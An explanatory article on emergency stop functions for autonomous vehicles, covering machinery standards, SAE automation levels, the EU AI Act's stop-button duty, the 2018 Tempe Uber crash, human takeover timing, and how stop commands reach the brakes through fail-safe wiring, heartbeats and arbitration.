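# Emergency stops in autonomous vehicles, and whether a human can always halt an autonomous system

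## What an emergency stop is, and what "a human can always halt it" claims

An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers with a single action to halt a machine and avert or reduce a hazard. The most familiar example is the red button on a factory machine, which someone hits to stop the rollers when a sleeve gets caught in them. Driverless cars and shuttles have their own versions, which may be a control for passengers or a radio command from staff elsewhere. The principle that a human can always halt an autonomous system, whatever its level of autonomy, extends this idea to any machine that runs without a person at the controls. Whether the principle holds depends on what it claims. This section starts with the factory button because engineers have specified in detail what it must do.

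### The red button

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for the emergency stop button in its standard ISO 13850. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that is started by a single human action and is meant to avert arising hazards or reduce existing ones. These hazards include harm to people and damage to the machine or the work in progress. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), lists normal operation as a source of hazards, along with malfunctions, unsuitable material and human error.

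ISO requires the emergency stop function to be available at all times and to override everything else the machine does, without impairing other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped worker. It also treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, so a manufacturer may not leave out a guard because the machine has a stop button.

Once pressed, an emergency stop button stays in. ISO made this mechanical latching compulsory in 2006, together with manual reset. The stop command persists until someone releases the device by hand where the command was given. Releasing it only permits a restart, and starting the machine takes a separate action. If the device is a wire or rope running along a machine, the instructions must tell staff to inspect the whole length before resetting it, to find out why someone pulled it.

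Machines can stop in different ways, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes electrical standards, sorts them in IEC 60204-1 by what happens to the power. A robot arm shows the difference:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains. The company uses this stop when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when a safety-related part of the controls develops a fault.
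- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the arm slows down along its path, and cuts it once the arm stands still.
- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but the drives stay live afterwards, as the table in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* sets out. The arm stands still under power.

A product manual from the motor manufacturer JVL restates the IEC rule that an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, with the choice based on a risk assessment of the machine.

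Two other requirements in ISO 13850 seem minor in a factory but are demanding on a road. The designer must ensure that the stop creates no additional hazards and needs no further intervention. The designer must also ensure that the person deciding whether to press it does not have to consider the effects. A worker who sees a sleeve caught in the rollers need not wonder what else will happen when the rollers stop, because the designer settled that question when designing the machine.

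The ISO standard for emergency stops does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, or to hand-held and hand-operated machines. On linked machinery, one button normally stops everything, but it may stop only a section if stopping everything together could create further hazards. So even in factories, the rule has only ever required a stop button where stopping the machine helps.

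### What changes when the machine is a car

Cutting power to a lathe, which is bolted to the floor, removes most of the danger. A car at speed keeps rolling after its motor loses power, and something has to brake it and keep it in its lane until it stops. A category 0 stop that cut power to the steering as well as the motor could therefore make matters worse. A controlled stop suits a car better, and its category depends on what happens after the car halts. If the car then cuts power to its drive, the stop is category 1. If the drive stays powered so that the car can move out of the way, the stop looks more like category 2, which the IEC does not accept as an emergency stop for machinery.

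The surroundings are also different, because other road users keep moving when the car stops, and a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit. Whether a stop lowers the risk depends on where the car is and what is behind it, and a designer cannot know either in advance. ISO's exception divides machines into those where a stop helps and those where it does not, but a car can move from one group to the other within a minute, as it passes from an empty side street onto a railway crossing. A stop made when continuing would have been safer is a false stop, and a well-meaning person can cause one by pressing a button in a moving car.

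Latching and reset also suit driverless cars poorly, because they rely on a worker near the machine who can see why it stopped and release the button. A driverless car may have nobody aboard. If the stop can only be reset by hand at the device, the car stays where it halted until someone travels to it and resets the stop.

### Who is expected to stop the vehicle

In ordinary driving, the answer is the driver. With automation, it depends on the level of automation under J3016, a scheme published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. The latest revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), rewords the short descriptions of the six levels. In outline, the levels are as follows.

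| Level | What the system does while engaged | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drive |
| 1 | Supports steering or speed | Supervise continually, intervene when needed |
| 2 | Supports steering and speed | Supervise continually, intervene when needed |
| 3 | Drives, under defined conditions | Drive after an alert or an evident malfunction |
| 4 | Drives, under defined conditions | No driving, even to mitigate risk |
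| 5 | Drives wherever humans can | No driving |

At level 3 and above, the equipment that drives is called the automated driving system (ADS). ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the counterpart to SAE's 2021 edition, defines it as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there.

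When normal automated driving cannot continue, the response by a person or the ADS is called the fallback. The minimal risk condition is the state the fallback aims to reach when the trip has to end. *Minimal risk condition*, a March 2022 definition from the British standards body BSI, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. Reasons for ending a trip include a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the ADS, a departure from the conditions it was designed for, and a driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition, such as braking in lane or pulling onto the shoulder. Recent UN texts call the minimal risk condition a "mitigated risk condition".

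At level 2, the person in the driver's seat stops the car with the brake pedal, so no special button is necessary. In SAE International's (2021) chart, drivers must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed to stay safe. The system disengages as soon as the driver asks, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide to the levels.

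At Level 3, the ADS does all the driving, and while it works properly, the person is not expected to catch what it misses. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, describes the belief that the person must do so as a common misconception. But when software or equipment fails, the person must take over and bring the car to a minimal risk condition, for instance by pulling over. In the table of roles, this person also decides whether such a stop is needed. If the person does not react, the car may still stop by itself as a last resort, called a "failure mitigation strategy". ISO gives stopping in lane as an example.

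A level 4 system handles its own fallback and brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without human driving. ISO gives a complete power failure as a severe example. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts with the driverless taxis of the American company Waymo as its example of level 4.

Level 3 is becoming scarcer. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its level 3 system in this year's revision of the 7 Series, and analysts expect Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models, after high costs and weak demand. In the United States, Mercedes-Benz now plans to work on level 2 and later on level 4, according to UA.News' *Mercedes to focus on Level 2 and Level 4 systems*, which cites the car magazine Motor1. If other makers do the same, most automated cars will have either a driver ready to brake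 or an ADS that needs no driver, and the second kind will test the principle that a human can always halt the system.

The J3016 levels do not determine whether a human can halt a vehicle. J3016 is a vocabulary, and SAE International states that it is not a safety standard. The vehicle's design assigns the roles that J3016 describes, whether or not anyone performs them, so a driver who ignores the road at level 1 is still the driver. J3016 does not require manufacturers to fit a stop control. Level 4 means that the ADS can end a trip safely without help, but it does not specify whether a passenger, a police officer or a remote operator can make the ADS end one.

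SAE's 2021 text allows the minimal risk condition to vary with the type of failure and the circumstances. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objected that this makes a claim of level 4 almost true by definition. If an ADS can only stop in its lane after a failure, and the minimal risk condition is whatever state that system can reach, then the system always reaches it and qualifies as level 4. But stopping in lane when the driver fails to respond is typical level 3 behaviour, so level 3 would disappear as a separate category.

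The Center proposes separating the attainable condition, which is the best this ADS can manage with its faults, from the expected condition, which is what a working ADS could manage given the state of the rest of the car and the road. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may amount to stopping in lane. When a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that would show whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in lane may be the attainable condition, but the shoulder is still the expected one, and the ADS has failed even if nobody is to blame. The proposal needs a line between the ADS and the rest of the car, which the Center concedes is hard to draw (a brake actuator could fall on either side). The distinction is still useful because a car described as "stopped" may have done the best it could and still ended up somewhere worse than a sound car would have.

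### Stops that no person orders

Many sudden stops are not emergency stops in the sense used here. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when it detects a likely collision, without the single human action that ISO requires of an emergency stop. SAE International does not count it as driving automation, because it intervenes only for a moment and does not change the driver's role. On a vehicle with an ADS, the ADS avoids crashes as part of driving, so its hard braking for a pedestrian is not an emergency stop either.

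An automated driving system (ADS) may also end the trip itself, for example after a sensor fault or when the weather becomes worse than its design allows. This is called fallback, and no person requests it. When a level 3 car stops because its user has not responded to a request to take over, the trigger is the absence of a human action, which is the reverse of an emergency stop.

A pull-over button is one of the awkward cases in between. When a passenger presses it, the ADS looks for a gap, changes lanes and parks. The passenger starts the stop with a single action, which meets that half of the definition. But the ADS carries out the stop, and the passenger may have pressed the button because the ADS was driving badly. A control that acts between the ADS and the brakes would depend less on the ADS working properly, but it would also lose the ADS's information about the traffic behind.

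### Four claims in one sentence

"A human can always halt it" can mean any of four things. Each of them includes the one before and adds a condition.

1. Some human can always send a stop command.
2. The vehicle always obeys the command, in the plain sense that it brakes to a halt.
3. It always obeys soon enough to matter, before the harm that the person wanted to prevent.
4. The resulting state is always safe.

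"Always" can be true of one of these claims and false of another. While an empty car is in a tunnel with no radio reception and nobody within reach, no one can send it a command, so every claim fails. Suppose instead that the car has a passenger with a working button, and a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead while the car is doing 50 km/h. The car covers that distance in about 0.36 seconds, before the passenger can react. The passenger can still send the command and the car will stop, so the first two claims hold, but the third fails. In a third case, the passenger presses the button in good time and the car stops promptly, but across a railway line. Here only the fourth claim, the one the passenger cared about, fails.

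On a factory machine the four claims tend to go together, because ISO 13850 requires something close to all of them. The stop function must always be available, override the other functions, and stop dangerous movement appropriately without adding hazards. Machines that cannot meet the last condition may fall under the exception. The general principle about autonomous systems has no such exception, and it is easy to mistake a promise that the first claim would justify for a promise of the fourth.

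The words "a human" also need care. The first claim is true if at every moment somebody could send the command, even if that is a passenger now and a remote operator five minutes later. The person who notices the danger may not be able to send it. For example, a cyclist beside a driverless truck cannot readily reach a stop button in the cab.

"Safe" can mean that the stopped vehicle puts people at less risk than it would have by driving on, which is roughly the test in ISO's exception. In a stronger sense, it means that the danger is over. A car stopped on a narrow shoulder at night with its hazard lights flashing may be safe only in the first sense.

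## Why give a human a stop control, and what it can prevent in time

A level 4 automated driving system (ADS) already stops the vehicle when it detects that it cannot continue. Adding a stop control for people costs money, and they will sometimes press it by mistake, so it needs a justification. The usual justifications concern undetected failures, authority over the machine and public acceptance. All of them depend to some extent on whether the person can act soon enough to change the outcome.

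### Reasons for a separate stop

The fallback of an ADS begins only after the ADS detects a problem, so it cannot protect against problems the ADS misses, which researchers call silent failures. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms, in which either the car's perception software misses a hazard or its planning software chooses a path that runs into one. In both cases the car keeps driving without an alert. A person looking through the windscreen may still see the hazard, because human eyesight fails for different reasons than a laser scanner or an image classifier does. If that person's stop command reaches the brakes without passing through the software that made the error, it protects against failures that the fallback cannot.

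However, the person is not a fully independent check, because darkness and fog make hazards harder to see for both people and cameras. In a simulator study by Wang and colleagues, drivers took over later and less often at night.

Another argument is that someone must hold authority over the machine. Philosophers and engineers have developed this argument under the name "meaningful human control". *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises it in two conditions. The system's behaviour must track the reasons of the relevant humans, and responsibility for that behaviour must be traceable to at least one human. A stop control meets both conditions minimally. The machine responds to at least one human reason, someone's judgement that it should stop, and a person can answer for having stopped it or not.

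One property that researchers derive from these conditions is that humans need sufficient ability, as well as authority, to control the outcome. Someone who has a stop button but only half a second to press it has the authority but not the ability. Holding that person responsible for the crash would nominally satisfy the tracing condition but would be unfair.

One argument for a stop control is that people will more readily share the road with a machine, or ride in it, if they know that someone can halt it. Reassuring passengers is one reason to fit a control in the cabin, even if hardly anyone uses it. In the simulator study by George and colleagues, drivers felt less in control when the automation resisted their steering, which fits the idea that people want a machine to give way to them. However, slower reactions to a failure went with higher ratings of control, the opposite of what the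 researchers expected. The link was modest, but it means that feeling in control is poor evidence that a person could have stopped the car in time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes this principle a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 4(e), the people assigned to this oversight must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or an equivalent that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state".

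This wording covers three of the four claims in the previous section, namely sending the command, halting and reaching a safe state. It sets no time limit, so the fourth claim, that the machine stops soon enough to matter, depends on the general requirement that oversight be effective.

The duty also has limits, so the Act does not require that a human always be able to halt the machine. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and providers need to build them in only when this is technically feasible. The duty concerns the people assigned to oversee the system, who would not automatically include a passenger or a pedestrian.

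Article 14 does not apply directly to ordinary road vehicles. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists EU laws that already set approval rules for products, including Regulation 2018/858 on the approval of motor vehicles and Regulation 2019/2144 on their general safety. It also covers two- and three-wheeled vehicles and civil aviation security, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025). For high-risk AI systems related to these products, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 of the Act apply, according to the current wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

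The Act still has an indirect effect. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two motor vehicle regulations so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes certain detailed rules under those regulations. Any duty to fit a stop control in a driverless car would come from those vehicle rules.

The current wording of Article 2 comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments dated 8 July 2026 that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces. The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Neither new date will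 bring Article 14 into force for cars, because of the exception for Section B.

### The benefit as a sum

Whether a stop control makes a vehicle safer depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the harm it causes. For a given distance, say a million kilometres of driving, the comparison is:

net benefit = p × q × H − f × h

- p is the number of dangerous failures that the ADS misses.
- q is the chance that a human notices such a failure and acts in time.
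- H is the harm that a timely stop avoids.
- f is the number of false stops.
- h is the harm that an average false stop does.

As an invented example, suppose an early ADS misses 10 dangerous failures per million kilometres, a human catches 40% of them, and each catch avoids 100 units of harm. The control then prevents 400 units of harm. If people also make 20 false stops over the same distance, each doing 5 units of harm, these stops cause 100 units and the net benefit is 300.

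Now suppose that the ADS improves and misses only one failure per million kilometres, but its passengers and supervisors become less watchful. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. If q drops to 20%, the control prevents only 20 units of harm. False stops still cause 100 units, so the net benefit is −80. Even if a person caught every failure, the net benefit would be zero.

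The number of false stops may not fall as the ADS improves. A smoother ride may alarm fewer people, but accidental presses, pranks and misunderstandings have little to do with how well the car drives. The share of mistaken presses therefore rises. In the example, one stop in six is useful at first, but only about one in a hundred is useful after the improvement.

The change in H is harder to predict. A better ADS may leave only rare and severe failures, which would make each successful stop more valuable, or it may handle the worst cases first.

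The factor designers can influence most is the harm of a false stop, which depends largely on where the vehicle halts. If pulling over safely instead of stopping in the lane cuts the harm of each false stop from 5 units to 0.5, the improved ADS in the example again has a small net benefit of 10. But pulling over relies on the ADS, whose failures the stop is supposed to cover.

Nobody has good figures for all five factors. People tend to discover a silent failure only after a crash or a near miss, which makes p hard to measure. Some evidence suggests that a stopping or slowing car is at risk from other vehicles. Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the fatal crash described below, the ride-hailing company Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. That count alone does not show that sudden braking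 caused these collisions, because human drivers get hit from behind too.

### How much room a stop needs

The chance of acting in time depends on distance. A vehicle travels some way while the person and the equipment react, and then further while it brakes. If v is its speed, t the total reaction time and a the deceleration, then:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a

Assume a person needs 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and act, the system needs another 0.3 seconds to apply the brakes, and the vehicle then slows at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. For comparison, the last column shows the machine reacting alone in 0.3 seconds.

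| Speed | Distance before braking, with a human | Braking distance | Total with a human | Total for the machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 25.0 m | 16.1 m | 41.1 m | 20.2 m |
| 105 km/h | 52.5 m | 70.9 m | 123.4 m | 79.6 m |

Waiting for a human to react doubles the stopping distance at 50 km/h. At 105 km/h, the wait adds about 44 m, but braking accounts for a larger share of the total. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, the person must see it about 3 seconds before the car would reach it at 50 km/h, and about 4.2 seconds before at 105 km/h.

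The assumed 1.5 seconds suits an alert person with a foot near the brake. A passenger who has to look up from a phone and find a button will take longer, and a remote operator also has to wait for the radio link. Each extra second adds 14 m of travel at the lower speed and 29 m at the higher one.

A late stop can still reduce the harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and the obstacle is 35 m away, 6 m short of the distance the car needs to stop. The car brakes over the last 10 m and hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. The benefit sum treats a catch as a yes-or-no event, so a careful estimate also has to count the partial benefit of a slower impact.

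### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90 driven by its ADS, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She could disengage the ADS at once by braking, steering or accelerating, or by pushing down a red knob on the centre console. The knob looked much like an emergency stop, but it only returned control to her, and she still had to press the brake pedal to stop the car.

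The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar first detected the pedestrian, and the ADS classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The ADS switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path |
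| 1.5 | The ADS found an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The ADS predicted a collision and began to suppress braking |
| about 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the ADS began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel, which disengaged the ADS |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

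The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

This was a silent failure because the ADS reported no sensor or system fault during the trip. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. The designers also had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

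Uber had designed the ADS to delay emergency braking for one second because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the ADS checked the hazard and looked for another path. The delay ended early if the operator took over, but the ADS gave her no alert during that second. If a collision was still avoidable afterward, the ADS braked up to its limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

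Even without the delay, the limits would have kept braking from reaching 7 m/s² before impact. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and the ADS detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors. Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, recreated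 the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The operator was therefore the main safeguard against a collision that the ADS could not avoid within its limits. Her phone was streaming a television show during the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

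The stopping-distance formula gives a similar answer. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 m from the point of collision and travelling at about 72 km/h. Under the assumptions above, it needed about 70 m to stop, so an alert person could have stopped it just in time.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked the cabin videos, although they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber had given the operator authority over the car but removed much of what would have helped her use it. The argument from authority is weakest in a case like this, because responsibility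 was easy to trace to the operator even though the company's decisions had made her failure more likely.

### How quickly supervisors intervene

The NTSB summarizes decades of research on how well people monitor automation, in factories, air traffic control and aviation, by saying that "humans are very poor at this task". One reason is that a silent failure gives no alarm until it is too late. The operator in Tempe could respond when there was an alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later.

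Wang and colleagues tested silent failures with 48 drivers, whose average age was 27.5, in a moving simulator of a level 2 car. Each driver faced six failures. In some, a pedestrian crossed against a red light or a parked car pulled out. In others, an obstacle kept the hazard hidden, and the driver had to anticipate it from cues such as a parked car. The hazard or cue was in view for 8 to 15 seconds. The researchers counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond a tenth of its travel.

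The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 recorded failures, about 15%. The average "takeover lead time" was 1.1 seconds. This appears to be the time left before the collision, since it was longer when drivers were more aware of the situation. It was about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds longer when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden.

The study's simulator paused as soon as the driver acted, so not all of the 85% of takeovers counted as successful would have stopped the car in time. With the system delay and braking assumed above, a driver travelling at 50 km/h who brakes 1.1 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle would still hit it at about 28 km/h. Steering might avoid the obstacle, but an emergency stop does not steer the car.

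George and colleagues compared two ways of sharing control, using 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In one mode, the driver and the automation both steered all the time, and the driver continually corrected the car's course. In the other, the automation steered until the driver applied enough force to the wheel to take over. On every automated trip, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist. Drivers who only stepped in when needed reacted more slowly, by 1.33 standard deviations, and came closer to a collision. The researchers detected reactions somewhat differently in each mode, which may explain part of the gap.

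Using an emergency stop resembles the slower mode, because the user does nothing until something goes wrong. A robotaxi passenger is even further removed from the driving than the participants, who had their hands on or near a steering wheel and no other task.

Both studies probably overstate how well people would do on the road. The drivers were young and knew that failures could happen. Wang and colleagues gave their drivers a practice failure. George and colleagues told their drivers to intervene when the automation behaved unsafely, then exposed them to eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving. The Delft team also recruited only students and researchers, and treats its findings as preliminary. Supervisors of a mature ADS might go months without a failure, and research on rare failures suggests they would do worse than the drivers in these studies.

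Display design can help to some extent. Wang and colleagues showed some drivers a display that outlined the objects the car had detected, so they could see when it had missed a pedestrian. These drivers were more aware of the situation than drivers without a display, and greater awareness was associated with more takeovers. Also showing the car's planned path raised trust the most, but it did not bring a comparable gain in awareness.

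### When a late control is still useful

These results support a serious objection to stop controls. If people rarely use the control and usually use it too late, it may give false assurance. The public believes that a human can intervene, and engineers who believe it too may leave out other protection. Leaving out protection is the more dangerous effect, and it happened in Tempe, where Uber relied on the operator in situations for which it had limited the automatic braking. ISO's rule that an emergency stop only complements other safeguards exists to prevent this.

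Many failures last much longer than the one in Tempe. A driverless car might follow a closed road towards a flood, circle a block repeatedly, or drag a piece of loose bodywork along the street. If a person has half a minute to act, the 1.5-second reaction time and a short delay on a radio link hardly matter. Stopping the car can also matter after a first impact. In Tempe, the car came to rest 58 m beyond the point of collision, and another car might keep driving if nobody stops it.

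An average value of q hides this difference. Suppose that four in five silent failures are over within two seconds, and that people catch 5% of those and 90% of the slower ones. The overall rate is then only 22%, but more than four fifths of the catches come from the slower failures. Someone who judged the control by its record in sudden emergencies would miss most of its value.

The reply justifies a stop control for failures that leave people several seconds or more to react, as long as false stops are rare or do little harm. It does not show that a human can always stop the vehicle in time. Sudden hazards need automatic braking that works without human input.

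Uber's changes after the crash followed this division. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's emergency braking active and no longer suppressed braking in emergencies. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The company limited its tests to 25 mph (40 km/h), a speed from which the car can stop in about 30 m even when a human has to intervene.

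## How a stop command reaches the brakes

A person who reacts in time still relies on equipment, called the stop channel, to turn a button press into brake pressure. In a driverless car, this channel has roughly six stages. A button or radio receiver takes in the command. A safety controller checks it, and an arbitration stage gives it priority over the ADS's commands. A brake actuator then builds pressure, the tyres slow the car, and a parking brake holds it once it has stopped. A fault at any stage can block the command, so the designer has to decide in advance what the car should do when each stage fails.

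### Wiring that stops the machine when it breaks

Designers keep current flowing through a stop button all the time, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut wire, a loose plug or a dead battery also interrupts the current, so the machine stops. If pressing the button closed a circuit instead, a cut wire would disable the button, and nobody would find out until someone needed it. Equipment that falls into a harmless state when it breaks is called fail-safe.

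In the 2000s, a team called Overbot built a driverless vehicle for a US desert race. In manual mode, the driver could release the brake only when a relay had current, which required the battery switch to be on and all three stop buttons to be released. The computers could work the throttle only through an electromagnet. It had no current in manual mode, so the computers couldn't work the throttle, but the pedal still could.

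Some faults keep the current flowing even when someone presses the stop button. The contacts inside the button may weld together, or two chafed wires may touch and carry the current around the contacts. Stop buttons therefore often have two sets of contacts in separate circuits, and the safety controller stops the machine if either circuit opens. If only one opens, the controller also blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault. Short test pulses on each circuit reveal wires that touch. A second circuit does not protect against a fault that affects both. Both sets of contacts usually sit behind the same button, and if they come loose from it, pressing the button opens neither circuit.

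With fail-safe wiring, a loose plug also stops the car, possibly in fast motorway traffic. A designer could make the car pull over when only one of the button's two circuits opens, and brake immediately only when both open. However, if one contact has welded shut, pressing the button in an emergency opens only the other circuit, so the car pulls over instead of braking immediately.

Two standards grade how reliable safety equipment must be. ISO 13849, for machinery, has performance levels from a to e, based largely on the estimated chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d requires that chance to be below one in a million, and level e below one in ten million. ISO 13850 requires at least level c for emergency stops. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D. A hazard's level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is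 in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. Hazards are harder to avoid in a car with no driver, so its brakes and steering tend to need the highest levels. Both ratings concern how reliably the equipment does what its designers specified, not whether stopping is the right response.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

In a wired emergency stop, a broken wire stops the vehicle. A radio link can work the same way if the sender transmits a heartbeat, a short message repeated many times a second. Each message restarts a timer in the vehicle, called a watchdog, and the vehicle stops if the timer runs out. It therefore stops if the signal is jammed, the transmitter fails or the vehicle loses the signal in a tunnel. The receiver also has to check that the messages are genuine, or anyone with a transmitter could fake the heartbeat and keep the vehicle from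 stopping.

*Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) reports tests by engineers at the Technical University of Munich on a prototype taxi that follows a path marked on a screen by a remote operator. When the operator pressed the emergency stop button, the taxi began a preset safety manoeuvre about 70 milliseconds (ms) later. It began the same manoeuvre by itself when the link failed, with a threshold of 80 ms for detecting the loss. These figures are encouraging, but the operator rarely drove the taxi faster than 5 km/h, and the team's public demonstration ran on a private mobile network at a test track. The results come from tests late in development, because nobody needed the emergency stop during the demonstration.

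A longer timeout causes fewer false stops but delays real ones. Suppose a transmitter sends a heartbeat every 20 ms, or 180,000 times an hour, and 1% of the messages are lost at random. With a timeout of 40 ms, two lost messages in a row stop the car. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which gives about 18 false stops an hour. With a timeout of 80 ms, it takes four losses in a row, and the chance falls to one in 100 million. If the link also drops out for 0.3 seconds twice an hour, when the car passes from one radio mast to the next, either timeout will stop the car each time.

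| Timeout | False stops from scattered losses | False stops from 0.3-second gaps | Distance covered at 50 km/h before the stop begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | About 18 an hour | 2 an hour | 0.6 m |
| 80 ms | One in about 560 hours | 2 an hour | 1.1 m |
| 500 ms | Practically none | None | 6.9 m |

Raising the timeout from 40 to 80 ms removes almost all the false stops from scattered losses, but if the link really has failed, the car travels half a metre further before it starts to brake. Raising it to half a second to tolerate the longer gaps adds nearly 6 m more. At 5 km/h, the car travels only 0.7 m in that half second. A timeout that shortens as the car speeds up would limit the distance, but it would also produce more false stops at the speeds where they do the most harm.

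A human may be unable to send a stop command to an empty car while it drives through a gap in coverage. If the car stops when the heartbeat stops, it does not drive for long without a link, so a human can send a stop command almost any time it is moving. A remotely driven car needs this, since it has no driver once the link is gone. For a level 4 car, stopping in every tunnel might do more harm than good, and its designers may prefer to accept that nobody can send it a stop command until it leaves the tunnel.

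Watchdogs also monitor the computers inside the car. A heartbeat message proves only that its sender is working. If a separate clock circuit sends it, the heartbeat continues even when the planning software has frozen. The planning software should therefore send each heartbeat itself, and only after it has finished a planning cycle. Even then, the watchdog cannot detect a wrong plan if the software finishes every cycle on time.

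### Arbitration between commands

The stop command may reach the brakes while the ADS is commanding more speed. An automatic emergency braking system or a safety driver may also be sending commands. For braking alone, a simple rule is to apply the strongest braking request and cut drive power on any stop request. The stop then works even if the ADS keeps sending commands. Some hardware, such as the brake module in Uber's Tempe test car, cannot apply this rule.

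Steering has no equivalent rule. If one computer requests a left turn and another a right turn, averaging the requests may steer the vehicle into an obstacle, and the larger request is not necessarily safer. A stop that involves steering therefore needs a way to switch between controllers so that only one is in charge at a time. Ackermann (2023), in *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems*, a dissertation from the Technical University of Darmstadt, warns that switching can be dangerous if the two controllers' planned paths are far apart, and requires checking beforehand that the paths match. Because every command passes through the single arbitration stage, that stage must also be protected at least as well as the button.

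### Redundant brakes and power

In a drive-by-wire car, electronic signals replace some or all of the mechanical links between the controls and the wheels. If the brake booster fails, a human driver can push the pedal harder, but an automated driving system (ADS) can't press the pedal, so the car needs a second way to brake.

Automotive IQ's *Safety Requirements* summarises SAE International's ranked requirements for such brakes. The first is adequate deceleration after any failure. The second is to keep the rear wheels from locking, which would make the car unstable, and the third is to keep the front wheels from locking, because locked front wheels cannot steer. Last, the car must stay secured at a standstill for an unlimited time, by a device independent of the one that stopped it. This is usually a parking brake with its own actuator, or a lock in the gearbox. A mechanical lock keeps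 holding without power, even if hydraulic pressure leaks away.

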